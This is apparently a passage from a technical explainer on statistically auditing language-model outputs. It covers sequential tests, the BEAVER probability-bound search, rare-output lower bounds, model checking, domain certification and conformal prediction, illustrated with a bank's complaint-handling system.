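The limits above also assume that the auditor chose the number of runs in advance and reports every test. Suppose the bank does the testing itself, and the true violation rate is 3%. A test of 100 runs will find no violations 4.8% of the time. If the bank repeats the test up to 20 times and reports only a clean result, it has a 62% chance of getting one. To prevent this, the bank could register the test before starting and publish the total number of runs.

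An honest tester can cause a milder version of the problem by checking the results as they arrive. Suppose she wants to show that the rate is below 3%, but it is exactly 3%. If she plans 99 runs and requires all of them to be clean, she has a 4.9% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 3%. If she sees one violation and extends the test to 157 runs, the number at which a planned test could allow one violation, she gets a second chance to pass if no more violations occur. Her risk of error rises to 7.5%, and every further extension adds to it.

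*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that testers often stop early because of budget limits or interim results, which invalidates standard tests that assume a fixed number of runs.

Sequential methods allow the tester to look after every run. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim she wants to disprove. Suppose she wants to show that the rate is below 1%. She starts with $1 and bets on each run, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. In this example, a clean run multiplies her money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a violation multiplies it by 0.1. If the rate is 1%, her expected gain on each run is zero:

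0.99 × (0.999 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

If the rate is higher, she loses money on average. Her chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20 unless the rate is below 1%. She can stop as soon as she has $20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses this approach to evaluate language models, states the general rule that rejecting the claim being tested once the money reaches 1/α keeps the risk of error at or below α, whenever the test stops.

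| Violations | Runs needed in a planned test | Runs needed with these bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |

A test that can be stopped at any time needs 11% more runs than one with a planned number of runs if there are no violations, and 24% more if there is one. Other sequential methods need many more runs when violations are rare. For example, *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a formula for the violation rate on one fixed prompt that gives an upper limit of 5.5% after 1,000 runs without a violation, compared with 0.3% for a planned test.

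Early stopping saves the most runs when the result is clear. *CITE* (2026) presents a sequential method for certifying results from repeated answers to one question. On one set of questions, at least 98% of attempts succeeded, with an average of about 12 runs. In a simulation with more evenly spread answers, 93% succeeded, with an average of about 234 runs.

A Bayesian tester avoids the stopping problem differently. She starts with a probability for each possible rate and updates it after every run. Her result depends on those starting probabilities but not on why she stopped. If she considers all rates equally likely at first, 100 clean runs leave a 5% chance that the rate is above 2.9%, almost the same as the zero-failure bound. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends the Bayesian approach for evaluating language models but warns that a change in the model during the test can invalidate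 the decision to stop.

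## Bounds computed from the model's own probabilities

An auditor who estimates how often an outcome occurs by counting runs always accepts some risk of error, and if she sees no violations, she can't tell whether one is possible. If she has access to the model's next-token probabilities, she can do better by adding up the probabilities of the responses in which the outcome occurs.

The possible replies to the overdraft complaint form a tree. It starts from an empty reply, each branch adds one token, and each path ends in a finished reply. One pass through the model's calculations, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token at one point in the tree. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its text.

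Suppose the bank requires every reply to explain how to appeal. The auditor explores part of the tree and finds finished replies with a total probability of 0.7 that meet the requirement, and others with a total of 0.1 that don't. The remaining 0.2 belongs to branches she hasn't followed to the end. The probability of meeting the requirement is therefore at least 0.7, if none of the remaining replies explain how to appeal, and at most 0.9, if they all do. These bounds are sound and don't depend on a confidence level.

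Resolving more branches narrows the range. If an unresolved branch has probability 0.15, and she follows it to the end and finds that 0.12 belongs to replies that meet the requirement and 0.03 to replies that don't, the bounds become 0.82 and 0.87.

### Exploring the likeliest text first

*BEAVER*, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, automates this search. The tool stores the explored part of the tree in a token trie, where responses that begin the same way share a path. The ends of the explored paths form the frontier. Each one is a finished response that satisfies the rule, a finished response that violates it, or a text the tool has not resolved yet. The search repeats three steps:

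1. Pick the unresolved text with the highest probability.
2. If it is a finished response, give it to the judge and record the verdict.
3. If it is unfinished, run one forward pass and add every possible next token to the frontier.

The search stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes. The bounds are valid after every step, so the user can also stop it earlier.

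In the paper's worked example, a model answers a request to list files with a computer command, and any response that contains a risky command such as "rm" (delete) violates the rule. The tolerance is 0.08. After eight forward passes, the tool has resolved four responses:

| Response | Probability | Verdict | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Satisfies | 0.30–1.00 |
| ls | 0.18 | Satisfies | 0.48–1.00 |
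| echo ~ | 0.10 | Satisfies | 0.58–1.00 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Violates | 0.58–0.91 |

The final gap is 0.33 although the tolerance is 0.08, because the tolerance applies to each unresolved text separately and their small probabilities add up. The tool could also have immediately rejected every response that starts with "rm" or another forbidden command, since nothing that follows can undo the violation. That would have avoided three forward passes and lowered the upper bound to 0.83.

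Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search order reaches a given tolerance with fewer forward passes than always expanding the most probable unfinished text. The proof relies on the fact that adding a token never makes a text more probable. To reach a tolerance of 0.001, any method has to expand every unfinished text with a probability above 0.001, and this order expands exactly those texts. Fewer than 1,000 texts of any one length can have a probability above 0.001, so responses of up to 32 tokens need fewer than 32,000 forward passes.

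The theorem is about reaching a tolerance, which differs slightly from reaching a verdict. In one test, a different search order used 30% more forward passes but certified 73 prompts as safe instead of 54, because it also explored some less likely texts.

### Results on five open models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. Depending on the task, a violation meant revealing an email address from a leaked collection, writing code that a rule-based checker flags as insecure, or writing text that a classifier scores as toxic. They capped responses at 16 tokens on the email task and 32 on the others.

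Here, a prompt counts as risky if the probability of a violation is above 10%, and as safe otherwise. If the lower bound is below 10% and the upper bound is above it, the prompt remains unclassified.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
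| Qwen3 30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on the other. Qwen3 4B had the fewest risky prompts on toxicity but nearly as many as Gemma on code. Across the five models, 46% of the code verdicts remained undecided.

The paper compares BEAVER with a sampling verifier that had the same budget. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky and used less than a quarter of the forward passes. On the code task, it certified 1.2 times as many. On the email task, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many forward passes.

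One prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks. The tool can process 32 prompts at once, so a task with 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one GPU, or two GPUs for the largest model. On toxicity, the judge took up 73% of the time, since it had to score every partial text.

The 300 prompts were a random sample from a larger set, so Wadhwa and colleagues could also apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number of risky prompts. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the email prompts in the larger set are risky, with 95% confidence.

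### When counting runs works better

The sampling verifier in this comparison draws responses at random and adds each one's exact probability to the satisfying or the violating total, rather than just counting violations. Its bounds are therefore sound too, but a repeated response adds nothing, and any single 32-token response usually has very little probability. BEAVER can rule out every response in a branch as soon as the branch's text becomes toxic, which probably explains much of its lead on that task.

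Sampling responses and counting violations would do much better than BEAVER. If a prompt leads to at least 5 violations in 20 runs, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its violation rate is above 10%. Gemma's responses were toxic at least 68% of the time on average, so most of its prompts would easily reach that threshold. Twenty runs of 32 tokens take at most 640 forward passes, compared with BEAVER's average of 595 on these prompts.

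Counting also works better for showing that violations are rare. Any unresolved text might violate the rule, so the computed upper limit on violations is at least the unresolved probability. The table shows this probability for Qwen3 4B on the code task. The last column gives the limit an auditor could state if she used the same number of forward passes on 32-token runs and found no violations.

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average unresolved probability | Limit from clean runs (95% confidence) |
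|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25% | 8.0% |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15% | 1.6% |

Lowering the tolerance to a tenth of its value requires five to seven times as many forward passes but reduces the unresolved probability by much less than half. The limit from clean runs falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

The computed bounds are far better when a few short texts have most of the probability. On the email task, BEAVER needed about 16 forward passes per prompt for Qwen3 4B, the same number as a single full-length run, and its bounds were only 0.4 percentage points apart on average. Its verdicts also have no sampling error, whereas an auditor who applies a 95% test to each of 300 prompts could expect as many as 15 wrong verdicts.

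### Showing that a rare response is possible

To prove that a response is possible, it is enough to find it and multiply its token probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt by adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses their search finds. The total can't exceed the true probability, however incomplete the search is. They can therefore use a rule of thumb to decide which branches to explore, because a poor one makes the bound less useful but still correct.

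The tests covered three open models, with responses of up to 128 tokens and temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Ordinary sampling never found a harmful response within the budget of 1,000 tokens per test. In one test, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful response ran from zero to 10%, while the new method gave a lower bound of 0.00013%, or about one run in 750,000. An auditor would need more than two million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a response that rare.

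Other bounds were too small to matter in practice. One was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, a probability too low to produce a visible case among any realistic number of customers. In two tests at temperature 0.2, the search found nothing and the bound was zero, which doesn't show that the model was safe.

The method gives no upper bound on harm, so it can certify a prompt as risky but never as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of it and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in all four comparisons. For Gemma on toxicity, for example, it certified 20 prompts and BEAVER certified 47. But that test used a threshold of 10% for violations, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer ones.

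Cooper and colleagues similarly compute lower bounds on the probability that a model reproduces text it has memorised. Their search keeps the 20 most likely partial texts at each step and adds up the probabilities of the finished texts that match the original exactly or nearly. For the passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces exactly with probability 0.143, the probability of an exact or near copy is at least 0.716.

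This bound takes about as much computation as 20 samples, whereas estimating a probability of 0.001 reliably by sampling could take about 100,000 samples. The method works well for memorised text because a 50-token text with a probability of 0.001 must have an average token probability of about 0.87, so few of its tokens can differ from the model's most likely choice. It works less well if the probability is spread over many different wordings. One version of the search also computes an upper bound, but Cooper and colleagues found it was often too loose to use.

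### Checking the order of steps

Some rules depend on the order of events in a response. For example, the bank might require the system to look up a transaction before it denies a refund. Engineers check such rules with probabilistic model checking, which represents a system as a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb applied this method to language models in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), treating each partial text as a state. To limit the number of states, they kept only the most likely tokens at each step and grouped the rest into a single "remaining" state.

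Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, turn this into sound bounds by treating all cut-off branches as unresolved. They also add a tool that further explores the cut-off branches with the most probability, and another that finds the most probable response that breaks the rule, so that an engineer can inspect it.

Spieker and colleagues tested a small model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. After training on 15% of the data, it gave the correct plan for every test part under greedy decoding. With sampling, an average of 9% of its probability was in unresolved branches. They treat this as a risk that the accuracy score does not show, but it is not evidence of errors, because those branches could contain valid alternative plans.

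One rule required shaping steps to come before surface-finishing steps. The model followed this rule with a certified probability of at least 90% on 25% of test parts after training on 10% of the data, and on 97% of test parts after training on 30%. The weakest version, trained on 1%, could produce a plan that started with a grinding step that belongs at the end. This plan had a probability of 0.35%, and greedy decoding would never have shown it. The explored branches of the better-trained versions contained no such plan, but Spieker and colleagues note that the unexplored branches still could.

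They then checked a model that writes chemical formulas as text. For the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, invalid outputs accounted for about two-thirds of the probability of finished outputs. Building the tree for one prompt took eight minutes on average, although the model has only 87 million parameters and the trees stopped at 20 tokens.

### Bounds that hold for any input

The methods above work for one fixed prompt, so adding even one word means running them again. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) presents a method that limits the probability of a given response whatever the user writes. The method changes the system instead of measuring an existing one.

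Their system, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text about the intended subject. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so no prompt can change its probabilities. The main model proposes a response y, and the system accepts it only if the main model's probability for y is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's probability G(y). Here N is the number of tokens in y and k sets how strict the test is. If the system makes up to T attempts before it declines to answer, then for every prompt x:

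P(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

Suppose an off-topic response has 10 tokens and the guide gives it a probability of 10⁻¹². With k = 2 and one attempt, the probability that the system produces this response is at most 2²⁰ × 10⁻¹², or about one in a million, for any prompt. If the main model assigns it a higher probability than that, the system rejects it.

Emde and colleagues tested this on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions, with k set so that the system rejected 10% of suitable responses. In each test, 95% of the off-topic responses had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. A medical model's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic test response, and to 47.7% with the stricter limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

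These limits apply to single responses, and the total for all forbidden responses can be much higher. If each of the more than 10¹² near copies of a 50-token passage had a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits would add up to more than 100, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues also can't list every forbidden response, so they use a finite test set.

The guide captures little of a response's meaning and scores it without the question. The system might therefore accept "Once a year" as advice on how often to shower, because it is a sensible answer about tax returns. For the bank, such a system could make off-topic replies very unlikely, but it couldn't prevent a wrong remedy, because "Refund due" and "Refund not due" are both ordinary banking text.

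### Length, settings and access

The main obstacle to computing bounds for a fixed prompt is the size of the tree. With an effective 1.2 choices per token, a 16-token response has about 18 effective versions, a 32-token response about 340, and a 128-token response about 14 billion. Growth may be slower in practice, because Yang and colleagues find that the number of effective choices often falls as a response gets longer. Counting runs avoids this problem, because the computation needed for one run grows only with the length of the response.

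A bank can keep the tree small by asking for the decision before the explanation. If the reply starts with a remedy code of 0, 1 or 2, one forward pass gives the probability of each remedy. If the explanation comes first, the auditor has to consider every explanation the model might write.

BEAVER also cuts responses off at the 32-token limit and checks only the truncated text, so its bounds don't cover violations that would have appeared later.

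The main results apply only to sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the code task for Qwen3 4B with other settings, the verdicts changed:

| Setting | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 103 | 53 | 144 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 | 189 | 9 |
| Greedy decoding | 85 | 215 | 0 |

A bank that uses a lower temperature should therefore calculate the bounds for its own settings, which also takes less computation because fewer texts have a non-negligible probability.

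Sound bounds can still differ slightly between calculations. Between two runs of the same test, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different token probabilities. The bounds are correct for the probabilities the server returned, but another auditor might need batch-invariant kernels to reproduce them.

These bounds depend on the judge as much as a count of violations does. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising the score at which text counts as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B from 243 to 201. BEAVER requires a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes a more general tree in which the judge's interpretation also has a probability. If a judge flags a response 90% of the time, 90% of that response's probability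 would count toward the probability of a violation.

The main practical restriction is access, because the calculation needs the probabilities of many possible next tokens at every point. Wadhwa and colleagues say their tool does not apply to models behind an ordinary commercial interface. Anyone can use it on an open model, and developers can use it on their own models before release. A bank that buys access to a closed model would have to ask the developer to compute the bounds, or go back to counting outcomes over repeated runs.

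### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models make the tree far too large, because a chain of reasoning can have thousands of tokens before the answer begins. BEAVER's partial solution is to sample a chain, hold it fixed and compute bounds for the answer that follows. The bounds are sound for that chain, but another chain could lead to a different answer.

Wadhwa and colleagues tried this with two open reasoning models, sampling 50 chains for each of 10 prompts from the toxicity task and 10 from the code task. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 7 of the 10 toxicity prompts and 9 of the 10 code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A bound computed after one chain would therefore be a poor guide to the model's overall behaviour on those prompts.

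They also checked whether a safe chain leads to a safe answer. On toxicity, the answer was certifiably risky after 5.8% of the chains in which DeepSeek's model decided to refuse, and after 3.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. But they could certify few of the other answers as safe. For the Qwen model, only 1 of 301 refusing chains led to a certified safe answer, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and the probability of each wording fell below the tolerance.

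On the code task, the answer was risky after 22% and 49% of the chains whose draft code had passed the checker. In the cases the researchers inspected, this happened because the draft stopped before the insecure line, not because the model switched from safe code to insecure code. Someone who read only the chain would have missed the problem either way.

An auditor could combine the two methods by sampling many chains, computing the probability of each answer after each chain, and averaging the results. In the earlier invented example, 60% of chains lead to a payment with probability 0.05 and 40% with probability 0.90. If the auditor records only whether each run ends in a payment, the variance is 0.39 × 0.61, or 0.238. If she computes the exact probability of a payment after each chain, the variance falls to 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.85², or 0.173. She would need only about 27% fewer chains for the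 same precision, and her result would still be an estimate with a margin of error.

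## Conformal prediction and what its guarantee covers

The methods so far describe what a system may decide, but not whether a decision is right. Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to add information about correctness. For each new case, it produces a prediction set, which is a list of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002.

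### Ranking a new case among old ones

Suppose the bank has 99 earlier complaints for which experienced staff have agreed on the right remedy. These are the calibration cases. For each new complaint, the bank wants a set of remedies that includes the right one at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure, which takes three steps:

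1. Give each calibration case a score, which is one minus the probability the system assigned to the right remedy. A high score means that the system considered the right remedy unlikely.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold.
3. For a new complaint, score every possible remedy in the same way and include those at or below the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.72, a remedy needs a probability of at least 0.28 to be in the set. For the overdraft complaint, the set contains "no action" (0.445) and "corrected record" (0.30), but not "payment" (0.255).

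The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 cases (the 99 old ones and the new one) is equally likely. This is true if all of them are random draws from the same stream of complaints. The score of the new complaint's right remedy is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 lowest. This is the same as being no higher than the 90th lowest of the other 99 scores, which is the condition for the right remedy to be in the set. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

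For n calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the right answer:

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

The upper limit assumes no tied scores. The formula uses n+1 because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases. With nine calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer.

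The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the technique as making no assumptions about the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid sets, but these would be random collections of answers, large enough to reach the target. A good score keeps the sets small. The score doesn't have to come from token probabilities, so a bank without access to them could use the share of repeated runs that end in each remedy.

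The 90% coverage is also an average over the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true coverage for any one set usually falls between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, it typically falls between 88% and 92%.

### Right answers and possible outputs

The regulator wanted to know which remedies the system can reach. A prediction set instead lists remedies that probably include the right one. In the example above, payment is not in the set, yet 25.5% of runs end in a payment.

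A narrow set can therefore accompany a wide output distribution. Suppose the 90th score is 0.55, so that a remedy needs a probability of at least 0.45 to enter the set. If the system gives the three remedies probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for a complaint, the set contains one remedy, but half of all runs end in a different one. With the same threshold, the set for the overdraft complaint would be empty, because its most likely remedy has a probability of only 0.445. An empty set can't contain the right remedy, so it counts towards the 10% of misses.

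A conformal set can also include outputs the system never produces. Suppose a system denies every complaint with probability 1 and is right 60% of the time. In the other 40% of calibration cases, the right remedy has a probability of zero and a score of 1. The threshold is then 1, and every set contains all three remedies, although every run ends in a denial.

This matters if the bank uses the size of the set to decide which complaints need a human, for example by letting the system handle a complaint alone when the set contains only one remedy. In that case, the bank should issue that remedy. If it draws a fresh sample instead, the customer in the first example has an even chance of getting a different one.

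### Building sets of texts

With three remedies, the bank can compare each one with the threshold. Nobody can do that for every possible reply in free text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, got round this by calibrating the sampling process, and most later methods for text build on theirs or react to it. Their procedure draws one response at a time:

1. Sample a response from the model.
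2. Reject it if its probability is too low for its length, or if it is too similar to a response already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Stop once the set as a whole scores high enough, or after 20 samples.

Each of the three tests (probability, similarity and stopping) has its own threshold. To choose the thresholds, Quach and colleagues try many combinations and count the calibration prompts for which the final set contains no acceptable response. A combination passes only if a binomial test, corrected for the number of combinations tried, rules out a failure rate above the target. With a single combination, 100 calibration prompts and a 10% target, the binomial test at the 5% level allows at most four failures. If no combination passes, the method returns no usable set.

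The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration prompts, a new prompt's set has at least a 1 − ε chance of containing at least one acceptable response. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets, whereas this version also limits the probability of drawing a calibration set that gives coverage below 1 − ε. The experiments use δ = 0.05.

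Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with its own criterion for an acceptable output. A chest X-ray report had to match a radiologist's on all 14 labels that a separate program extracted. A news summary had to overlap enough with a human-written one, and a trivia answer had to match a reference exactly. Over 100 trials per task, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules that used the model's probabilities produced smaller sets than drawing a fixed number of samples did, less than half the size when averaged over the targets.

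The guarantee covers only one acceptable response per set, so the others may be wrong. A doctor given a set of five X-ray reports would still have to work out which to believe.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a single response into claims, score the confidence in each, and delete those below a calibrated threshold. With probability at least 1 − α, all the remaining claims are correct. A strict target can leave very little of the response, because deleting every claim also satisfies the guarantee. The method judges claims one at a time, which suits a list of facts better than an argument whose later steps depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends it to reasoning by requiring that the remaining claims also form a coherent argument.

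### When no sample is right

All 20 of a model's samples may be wrong, in which case no threshold can select a correct answer. In *COPU*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for assuming that every batch of samples includes a correct answer. They add the correct answer whenever it is missing. This may be useful for measuring a model's uncertainty on a test set, but the bank couldn't do it for a new complaint because it wouldn't yet know the correct answer.

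Noorani and colleagues deal with the problem by allowing the set to include an extra label that stands for "everything else". A set with this label counts as covering the right answer, even if no sample was correct. The usual guarantee then holds for any α, so the set contains the right answer or the label with probability at least 1 − α. But a set with the label gives the user almost no information, so the method is designed to include it rarely.

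It does this in two ways. The first is a rule for when to stop sampling. Noorani and colleagues estimate how much one more sample would lower the missing mass as 2N₂/t², where t is the number of samples so far and N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. If three answers have appeared exactly twice in 20 samples, one more sample should lower the missing mass by about 6/400, or 1.5 percentage points. The method stops sampling when the estimated drop falls below a threshold, which leaves more samples for questions where they are more useful.

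Each sampled answer gets a score of one minus its estimated probability, so its score is at most 1, while the label's score is two minus the estimated missing mass, which is at least 1. The label therefore enters a set only after all the sampled answers, and it enters first for the questions with the most estimated missing mass.

The tests used 250 questions about geometric shapes, 300 school maths problems and 250 questions about dates, with two open models. Noorani and colleagues added the same label to the method of Quach and colleagues and to SCOPE-Gen, a later variant, and gave all three the same average number of samples. The table shows how many sets needed the label:

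| Task | Target coverage | Quach and colleagues | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School maths | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

SCOPE-Gen exceeded its target by eight points on both shapes and dates, which may partly explain why it used the label more. Neither of the older methods was designed for such a label.

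Another approach is to find out in advance which coverage targets are unreachable. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw 20 answers to each calibration question and count the questions for which none is acceptable. If 30 of 199 questions have no acceptable answer, the minimum risk level is 30/200, or 15%, so the bank can't promise 90% coverage with 20 samples. For any error rate α at or above the minimum, the method guarantees that the set contains an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α.

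This guarantee has a small gap. The formula for choosing the threshold also allows for a failure on the new question, so in the example it requires an error rate of at least 31/200, or 15.5%. With the 2,000 calibration questions that Li and colleagues used by default, the difference is 0.05 percentage points.

The tests used six sets of 4,000 questions, including medical and financial ones, and five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Coverage typically missed the target when the chosen error rate was below the achievable minimum, and was otherwise close to or above it. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but with diminishing returns. The judge accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference reaches a set threshold, and a higher threshold raises the minimum because fewer answers are acceptable.

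Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, shows how large the shortfall can be when sets contain only sampled answers. The study, from November 2026, drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. The target was 90% coverage. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Question set | Right answer among the samples | Coverage | Average number of answers in a set |
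|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 94% | 1.0 |
| TriviaQA | 81% | 81% | 1.8 |
| PopQA | 53% | 53% | 1.7 |
| SimpleQA | 37% | 37% | 1.8 |

The prediction sets for SimpleQA were about as small as those for TriviaQA, so a user couldn't tell from their size that coverage on SimpleQA was only 37%. They probably stayed small because the model kept repeating the same few wrong answers. A larger model helped only a little, raising the share of questions with a right answer among the samples from 61% (Qwen3-8B) to 66% (Qwen3-32B) across all datasets.

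Azizi also trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the samples would include the right answer. Averaged over 78 evaluations, coverage was 74% on the questions the classifier selected and 65% on all questions. If a share ρ of the selected questions has no right answer among the samples, coverage on the selected questions can't exceed 1 − ρ. Because the classifier made mistakes, coverage often still couldn't reach the 90% target.

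Azizi tested how well the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass identifies questions whose right answer is missing from the samples. It did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, for instance, the estimate is zero. The calibration step of Noorani and colleagues still exceeded the target in this test, but only by adding the label to 85% of questions. Azizi's own detector also met the target, adding the label to 46%.

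### Coverage on hard cases

Suppose 80% of the bank's complaints are clear, and for these the set always contains the right remedy. The other 20% are hard, and for these the set contains the right remedy only half the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, as the bank promised, even though coverage for hard complaints is only 50%.

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, meaning coverage that holds on average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but might never be right for those under 25.

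The simple score used above tends to cause this problem. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it gives the smallest sets on average but covers hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds answers in order from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. An unclear complaint then usually gets a larger set. They also suggest checking coverage separately for sets of each size, because average coverage can look adequate even when coverage is low for one size.

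If the bank knows which groups matter, it can calibrate each one separately. The threshold for overdraft complaints would come from earlier overdraft complaints, and the threshold for card disputes from earlier card disputes, so both groups would have 90% coverage. But every group needs its own labelled cases, and the bank must be able to assign a complaint to a group before knowing the right remedy. Coverage can still be uneven within a group.

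The customer would prefer a guarantee for her own complaint. Barber and colleagues explain why no useful method can give one without assumptions about the data. When cases have features that almost never repeat exactly, the calibration data contain no other case identical to hers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a second world that matches the real one except in a tiny region around her case, where a different answer is right.
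2. The region is so small that the calibration data almost certainly include nothing from it. The data therefore look the same in both worlds, and so does her prediction set.
3. A method that promises 90% coverage for every case in every possible world has to cover the different answer too.
4. The same applies to any answer, so the set has to allow for all of them.

For numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure, the interval would have to be infinitely long on average. With three possible remedies, the prediction set would have to include each one at least 90% of the time, whatever the complaint. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome of a single case.

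Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that coverage should hold in every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases. A bank that wants 90% coverage in every group containing at least 20% of complaints can easily meet this requirement by aiming for 98% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 2% of complaints, fell in a group containing 20% of complaints, coverage in that group would still be 90%. But 98% coverage requires much larger sets, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. The requirement becomes more manageable when it applies only to groups of similar cases instead of every conceivable group.

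### When the users or the model change

The ranking argument fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases, and the fix depends on what changed. If the bank updates its model, the 99 complaints and their correct remedies are still valid, so the bank can score them again with the new model and recompute the threshold. If customers start to make different kinds of complaints, or use chatbots to write them, the bank needs new labelled cases. If its refund policy changes, staff also have to reconsider the old labels.

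The same question can get a different score if the surrounding text changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models were given invented messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

The bank may not notice a fall in coverage, because it can't tell whether a set contains the right remedy until someone has worked out what the right remedy is. Staff would have to keep labelling a random sample of new complaints to detect a fall. Checking only the decisions that customers appeal wouldn't be enough, since people are more likely to appeal when the remedy is wrong. Coverage among those cases could be far below 90% even if overall coverage hadn't changed.

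### Predicting the next output

An auditor can also use the same ranking argument to describe what a system will do. She doesn't need to know the right answer, and the method works for a single case because she can run the same complaint as often as she likes, whereas staff can determine the right remedy for it only once.

Suppose the system proposes a payment in dollars, and the auditor runs one complaint n times. If these runs and the next one are exchangeable, the next payment is equally likely to have any rank among the n+1. It is the highest with probability 1/(n+1) and the lowest with probability 1/(n+1). Otherwise it falls between the lowest and highest payments the auditor has already seen:

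P(next output falls within the range) ≥ (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With 39 runs, the probability that the 40th falls within their range is 38/40, or 95%. If the 39 payments range from $0 to $60, the auditor can use that range as a 95% prediction for the 40th. Ties can only raise this probability, provided the range includes its end points. For an upper limit alone, 19 runs are enough, because the 20th has a 1/20 chance of being the highest. The method also works for text if a judge turns each reply into a number, such as a toxicity score.

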